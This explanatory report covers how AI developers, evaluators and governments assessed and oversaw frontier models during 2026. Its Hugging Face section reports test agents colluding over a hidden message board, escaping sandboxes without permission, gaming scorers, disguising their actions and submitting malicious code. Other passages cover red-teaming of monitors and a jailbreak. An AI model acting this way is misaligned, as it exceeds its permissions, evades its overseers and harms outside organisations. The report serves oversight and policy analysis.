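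Next, Anthropic counted the safeguards that should stop a misbehaving model. Some block an action before it takes effect, such as a filter that stops dangerous commands or a reviewer who can reject changes to the company's code. Others work afterwards, such as software that searches records of agents' actions and flags anything suspicious.

Safeguards can have weaknesses, and people can forget to turn them on. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same to OpenAI's monitoring, with similar results. Anthropic also discloses in its report that agents with access to sensitive resources once ran without monitoring or restrictions, one of several lapses that Mowshowitz lists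 in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Models are also becoming harder to monitor as they improve.

The written argument on misalignment brings this together in eight claims. Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It divides the missed misalignment into a pervasive kind, which would affect nearly everything a model does, and a kind that appears only in certain situations. It argues that each is unlikely, would do little harm, or would have to get past the safeguards. Some of the claims are weaker than others. Anthropic thinks it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe pervasive misalignment, but that if it has, the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Another of the eight claims is that the staff thought of enough threats.

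In its simplest form, an argument like this multiplies three probabilities:

*P*(catastrophe) = *m* × *c* × *u*

Here *m* is the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, *c* the chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and *u* the chance that the safeguards then fail. Multiplying invented values of 5%, 4% and 50% gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model is far more capable and *c* rises to 80%, the risk becomes 2%, even though *m* and *u* have not changed. It therefore matters which of the three numbers keeps the risk low.

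People inside the company also decide whether the case is good enough. Anthropic requires a review before it deploys a model internally. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that large advances in capability need approval from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust. In 2025 two employees who had not written the pilot report reviewed it. In 2026 Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment, which considers whether people can rely on models like Claude.

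### What METR accepted and what it did not

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published its review of the misalignment chapter on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk in July had probably been low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

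In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but rejected much of the company's support for that conclusion. METR's own reason for agreeing will not hold for long, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and described the review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one of the review's most important conclusions, but the public cannot check it without those examples.

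The review also came too late to affect the decision it examined. It covered the models as of July, and by late October Anthropic had been using them for months. METR examines some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but the developer still decides whether to release them.

METR had once before agreed with a company's conclusion but not its argument. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that its models would automate research and development, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that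 the model could not do the research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review.

METR's second review of the same danger was more critical of Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again rated the risk from July's models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought that the public report "overall understates" how much development was speeding up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had far more access for this work than before, including about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted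 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR takes no fee for its reviews. Donors pay for them, and committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Boston 25 News notes that developers give METR access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator can do little without either, so a company still has some leverage over METR.

Preparing records for outside reviewers can expose a company's mistakes before the reviewers read them. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the internet. In August, while collecting records to show METR, Anthropic staff noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident,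 from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

### When caution delays a release

Developers sometimes change their plans because of their own risk assessments. Anthropic held its Mythos model back until June 2026 because it wanted stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it offered the model only to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence work, as Amodei explains in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints. He says this gave many companies time to secure their systems before such capable models became widely available. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that after a wave of misalignment incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety.

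Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is better evidence of restraint than a promise in a safety framework, because the company gave up sales it could have made by releasing the model more widely. It also suggests that commercial pressure does not always prevail. Mowshowitz accepts that the safety decisions Amodei lists were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. A company that delays a release may also still let its own staff use the model.

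### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who work from a finished report see mostly what the developer chose to include. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer should admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

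Amodei's idea of placing supervisors inside AI companies comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. These supervisors can watch decisions being made and ask about a problem before it appears in a quarterly report. A similar supervisor at an AI company might see a worrying result during training, months before anyone writes it up.

Anthropic began to carry out the promise on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, got a much narrower role. The table compares the terms of both arrangements with those of METR's October review.

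| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, for the October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything Anthropic does not veto or redact |
| METR, as embedded evaluator | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
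| SecureBio | Material for a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |

The right to dispute a redaction is an improvement because it lets METR tell the public that Anthropic removed something important without good reason, though METR cannot reveal what the company removed. The November reports on automated research do not show how well embedding works, because METR began them under a separate, earlier agreement.

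The other large arrangement is harder to defend as independent. Accenture, a consulting firm, will also evaluate Anthropic's models from inside, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not obviously meet this standard, because Anthropic pays it and it relies heavily on Claude Code.

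Some critics think METR's team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and says that six people with an employee's access will have so many documents that they will leave much of the material unread. METR's other staff cannot easily help. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the embedded team is walled off from its colleagues.

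A more serious weakness, which more people would not fix, is that Anthropic can withdraw the access it has given. METR's team is inside Anthropic by invitation and has no power to stop a training run, whereas a bank is legally required to admit its supervisors, who can order it to change what it does. Anthropic accepts that the comparison with banks is imperfect. The company decides which evaluators to admit, which of three levels of access each one gets, and what stays off limits. Days before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

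If the company ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public that it had lost access, and investors and legislators would want to know why. That may well protect the evaluators while they find only minor problems. It is less reassuring in the most important case, where they find something that would force the company to stop earning money from its best model. Amodei evidently does not think voluntary access is enough either, because in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he asks for legislation that would include embedded evaluators. Legal powers would not guarantee results, as the Swiss regulator showed when it failed to use its strongest powers on Credit Suisse.

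Evaluators also need something definite to check. Cotra warns that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standard, precise safety claims that somebody could prove wrong, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An evaluator at an AI company often has no equivalent of the capital requirement that a bank examiner checks, and has to judge instead whether an argument is convincing. Two competent evaluators may disagree about that.

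She proposes making more of the evidence public so that other scientists can debate it and standards can develop. This conflicts with Anthropic's wish to keep rivals from copying how it speeds up research. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict over only part of what companies withhold. Many safety findings, such as how often monitoring missed a rogue agent, would do little to help a competitor build a faster agent.

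### Risks that drop off the list

Even a good assessment covers only the dangers the company chose to include. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) compared the safety and compliance documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from 2023 to 2026. He calls a danger an "orphan risk" when it matters to society but falls outside what these companies are organised to manage.

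Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, treated a model's power to change people's beliefs as one of four major risks, and rated it on its own scale from low to critical. The other three were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025. By then it had limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would instead deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 OpenAI brought back much of the same risk, under the name "harmful manipulation", in a document it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Maynard sees little sign that manipulation had suddenly become more likely, but regulators now helped to determine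 which risks OpenAI listed.

He finds four filters that decide which risks survive when companies write their own frameworks:

- Measurability favours dangers that a test can score. It is easier to test whether a model can find a software flaw than whether it slowly changes what a country believes.
- Severity removes harms below a chosen floor, even if they are likely or affect many people a little.
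- Auditability favours risks for which a company can document that it followed a procedure.
- Competitive cost works against risks that would be expensive to control while rivals ignore them.

The first two filters have a good defence. A framework that tracked every possible harm would be vague, and OpenAI could reasonably decide that a threshold nobody knew how to measure was not protecting anyone. The company still deals with persuasion, but it gave up the published thresholds that would have let outsiders notice a failure. The fourth filter is harder to excuse, since the cost of preventing a danger does not make the danger any smaller. Maynard discloses that his paper began as a draft by Fable 5, a model made by one of the companies he studied, though he then spent three days rewriting it.

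The framework a company writes to comply with the law can cover less than its voluntary policy. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework alongside its voluntary policy, and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. If both are right about the facts, the compliance framework leaves internal deployment largely to Anthropic's discretion, even though Anthropic considers it the likelier route to a misalignment catastrophe.

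### Why acceptable risks may not add up to an acceptable total

Each company assesses itself, but everybody is exposed to all of them at once. Suppose that five companies each run a 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, that their risks are independent, and that society would tolerate 2% in total. Each company writes an honest report, finds its own 1% well below the limit, and carries on. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

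1 − (1 − 0.01)^5 = 4.9%

a year, more than twice the limit. Over ten years at the same rate it is about 39%. To keep the yearly total to 2%, each company would have to stay below about 0.4%, and a sixth company would lower everybody's share again.

Independence is a strong assumption. If a common cause would make all five fail together or not at all, the total risk is only 1%. But the estimates could all be too low, because companies use similar tests. If those tests all miss the same problem, the real risk might be 3% each, for a total of 14% if failures are independent. Comparing the five reports wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all agree.

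The total risk can even go unreported by every company. Suppose a criminal group needs help from any one of five equally capable models to build a weapon, and access to at least one creates a 2% chance of catastrophe. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, because the group would use another, so all five companies could truthfully report zero added risk while the world faces a 2% chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this because it calls for candor in risk reports about a model's absolute risk, even when the model adds little to what competitors already offer.

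Real reports are harder to combine than these examples. Nobody can add one company's "low" to another's "acceptable", and an orphan risk counts as zero in every company's total. The companies would at least have to use the same definitions and cover the same period. METR tried this in a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. All four took part voluntarily. The study covered only that danger, and left out xAI and every developer in China.

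## Who responded when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Only OpenAI could have stopped the agents, though Hugging Face could shut them out of its own systems. Everyone else who responded did so after the attack was over.

Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training runs and cybersecurity tests repeatedly acted outside their tasks. They exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, reached the internet without permission and took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems. The July tests measured how well models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were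 inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. No human directed the individual steps, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, published in September by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before anyone at Hugging Face did. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates:

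- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test who were using a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
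- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate. On 20 July they linked their agents to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

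Stopping the June test would not by itself have prevented the attack, because agents from later runs carried it out. OpenAI had a better opportunity to prevent it on 7 July, when it restarted its tests two days after discovering a serious compromise. The staff who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response, who had the authority to stop the tests, did not know that it existed or what it meant.

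OpenAI's first public account was also incomplete. The company did not reveal until the Black Hat security conference in early August that agents had spent weeks exploiting its testing systems before the attack, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI, as it explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It cut off the agents' access on 13 July but could not switch them off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models never left OpenAI's computers. On 19 July, agents broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems.

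### What OpenAI let METR examine

METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI agreed to it. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's own report, describes the terms. OpenAI chose the dates they could study, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any information that was not already public. It also gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Neither they nor OpenAI's own researchers could run the research model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.

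Using roughly 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote, the investigators still learned that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system, rather than stealing the answers. METR says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report mentions.

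METR acknowledges two weaknesses in its investigation. The investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

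The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR said beforehand that its review would not establish the root cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would require investigators to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted a law forcing companies to admit investigators after a serious incident.

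### What the UN panel and the authorities added

The UN panel had no access to OpenAI's records and relied on what the two companies and METR had published, along with wider research. Its brief of 21 September therefore added few facts about the case. The panel put the case in context by comparing the agents' behaviour with findings from other research on misalignment, and warned that stopping this attack does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. It made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

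American states could demand more. In August, a coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI for an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had a binding agreement with the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that when Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company promised to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. The agreement did not prevent the attack, and Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance.

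The state's complaint contains information that OpenAI had not made public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Most of the 80-plus cases may have been minor, and the figure does not mean agents carried out 80 successful attacks.

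The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. It alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. OpenAI had said in its August report that staff who received a severe alert should pause the activity unless they could rule out danger within 30 minutes.

California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would bring $400,000 in penalties, a trivial sum for OpenAI. No court has ruled yet, and one could count far more violations, but an order to change how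 the company tests its models would probably matter more. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Two larger authorities were slower to act publicly. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

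The table counts each delay from 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

| Responder | Access | Legal power over OpenAI | Delay | Could it have stopped the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems | None, unless it sued | 2 days to shut them out | Only on its own systems |
| OpenAI | Its own models and records | Full control of its own tests | 9 days to link its agents to the attack | Yes |
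| METR and Redwood | What OpenAI supplied | None | 46 days to report | No |
| UN panel | Published accounts | None | 72 days to report | No |
| California | OpenAI's answers and subpoenaed records | Can ask a court for orders and penalties | 128 days to sue | Not in July, but a court could restrict later tests |
| FTC | Subpoenaed records | Can act against unfair or deceptive practices | About 3 months until it confirmed the subpoenas | Not in July |
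| European Commission | OpenAI's answers to its questions | Can investigate and fine | No formal investigation after 146 days | Not in July |

The authorities' delays made less difference to the attack itself than it might seem, because the attack lasted only about two and a half days. Even a regulator that could halt a test immediately would have needed someone to tell it that the test had gone wrong, and OpenAI did not know that until a week after the attack ended.

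### Misaligned goals or poor security

Observers disagree about what the incident was a warning of. Bonta rejects the idea of a rogue AI and calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what their training and surroundings encouraged, and that calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the software. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special expertise in AI, also blame the poorly secured test environment and the missing safeguards.

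OpenAI's own findings support much of this. Its staff restarted the tests after finding a security compromise. Many of the 898 tasks may also have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later experiments, giving the agents the instructions and software from OpenAI's products cut their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

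The other reading focuses on what the agents did once they had the opportunity. Their instructions limited them to one way of solving each task, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Of 533 agents active on the message board at the time, over 90% quickly joined in anyway, though at least one refused because it judged the attack malicious. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. About 7% of the records contained small tests in which an agent had made one action look like another. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

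A government laboratory with no product to sell has seen the same kind of behaviour, which makes it harder to blame only OpenAI's culture. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. One agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute had allowed internet access and removed some safeguards, so the result does not show how often ordinary products misbehave.

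Tucker and colleagues warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of a mind with motives. This warning is fair for METR's account of why the agents attacked, which relies partly on such text. It does less to weaken the claim that they pursued a goal nobody had given them, since hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the scoring system. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers, and in the cases METR saw, agents that wanted to tamper with their own records meant to deceive only the automated scorer. But METR also describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless.

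The agents got out because of poor security, and their training helps to explain why they tried. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that cheating became more common as training went on. The UN panel accepts both explanations. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), it calls overlooked cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but considers training that gives agents goals of their own the more serious concern. I think the panel is right, because a properly sealed test environment would have protected Hugging Face in July, but it would not have made the agents any less inclined to cheat.

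It is harder to establish how much weight each cause deserves, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for evidence about both. California's lawsuit could produce more evidence about negligence without requiring anyone to settle what an AI agent wants. The UN brief cautions that it is difficult for courts to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care with a technology this new.

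### What aviation has that AI lacks

The UN panel also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. By July 2026, several organisations held evidence of part of this one. OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging messages since May. The UK institute's agents attacked real projects in July. Claude had broken into another organisation's systems in January, though Anthropic did not notice until August. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that lists the attack on Hugging Face in *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing* (2026). The monitor relies on news reports, so it misses whatever companies keep private.

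Aviation has a better system. After a serious crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates whether or not the airline agrees, and it can subpoena records. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report near misses confidentially to a NASA programme. International rules let the countries where an aircraft was built and registered take part in the investigation wherever it crashes.

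These reports produce figures that people can use to check claims about safety. When a magazine article suggested that American flying was becoming less safe, Daleo could test that against NTSB data in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. The NTSB had counted 1,201 civil aviation accidents in 2024, or about 4.5 per 100,000 flight hours, down from 5.6 in 2020. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for AI agents, because OpenAI's 80 cases and the UK institute's 10 runs come from different kinds of test, and outsiders do not know how many tests OpenAI ran. On 16 October, three US agencies published a common definition of a "control incident", which could help, but its use is voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that harms from these systems are harder to classify because they vary much more than those in a single industry.

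People do not always act on good records. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, had missed years of warning signs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026). OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they let the June test continue.

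Reporting early would still have given somebody outside OpenAI a chance to object. American aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. An equivalent rule for AI would have required OpenAI to report the compromise it found on 5 July before it restarted its tests on 7 July. To prevent the attack, the recipient would have needed to understand the report within two days and have the power to stop the tests from restarting. In aviation, the power to ground a plane belongs to the FAA, not the NTSB.

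## What national authorities can inspect, demand and stop

Several governments already hold some of the powers that an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration would need, though no such agency exists. These governments differ in what developers must report, whether officials can test a model before release, whether the rules cover a company's own use of its models, and whether anyone can order a halt. The table shows the position in early December 2026 and includes the European Union because EU law binds developers directly.

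| | What must developers report? | Can officials test unreleased models? | Do the rules reach internal deployment? | Can officials order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States (federal)** | Nothing specific to frontier AI | If the developer agrees | Barely | Only indirectly, for example through export controls |
| **California** | Safety framework, serious incidents, risks from internal use | No | Yes, through reports | No, but the state can ask a court |
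| **New York (from January 2027)** | Much the same as California, but faster | No | Yes, through the safety framework | No, but the state can ask a court |
| **European Union** | Systemic risks, serious incidents | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| **United Kingdom** | Nothing specific to frontier AI | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | No power specific to AI |
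| **China** | Details of services for the public | Yes, before a public launch | Mostly not | Yes, for services to the public |

### A review that American companies can decline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the main federal policy on frontier models, on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence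 or approval for developing or releasing a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. The focus on hacking creates another gap, because a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at automating AI research might never qualify for review.

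On 4 August, the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it, so outsiders know about it only from leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, even though Chinese ones are among the models that worry Washington most.

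One reported term would limit the access that the developer's own employees have to the model during the review. Governments have rarely tried to restrict how a company uses a model it has not released. But companies submit models when they are almost ready to launch, and employees may have been using them for months by then.

Some of the secrecy is hard to justify. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments should review powerful models before release. But she points out that American export law has long combined public thresholds with secret methods. Companies could look up which encryption key lengths or processor speeds would trigger controls, while the government kept its assessment techniques classified. She suggests a similar public threshold for AI, such as the amount of computation used in training. Officials would still need to test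 for dangerous abilities, because developers can make a model much more capable after pre-training with little extra computation. She also wants models to be cleared for release automatically when the review period ends, unless officials name a law that lets them hold the model back and explain why they are using it.

### How one letter took two models offline

The Commerce Department restricted access to two models while officials were still designing the voluntary review. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. By De Mooy's count, the shutdown lasted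 nineteen days.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found other public models could do the same. Anthropic argued that if the government held every developer to this standard, nobody could release a new frontier model.

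Rozenshtein, a law professor, says this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company and takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter to Anthropic cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a section of the export regulations on foreign military intelligence.

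It is unclear whether these powers cover a model that customers use over the internet. The weights never leave the company's servers, and the United States has not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers from a model might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog replies that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. The government withdrew the order before a court could rule on the question.

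Even at its strictest, the order did not halt development. As Anthropic described it, American employees could still use both models and train new ones. The immediate effect was to take a product away from customers. Over time, losing its foreign researchers would have hurt the company badly, and Rozenshtein warns that the order could have shut out some of the people needed to fix the alleged flaw.

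The government also obtained promises about future models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases. The executive order had ruled out mandatory approval only ten days before the shutdown began. OpenAI received no order, but it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the White House's request, while objecting that this should not become "the long-term default", as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

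### A testing centre without a permanent director

The Commerce Department also houses the government's specialist AI testers, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt in September.

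The centre depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it early access to major models before Trump's second term, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could measure what a model can do rather than how well its filters work.

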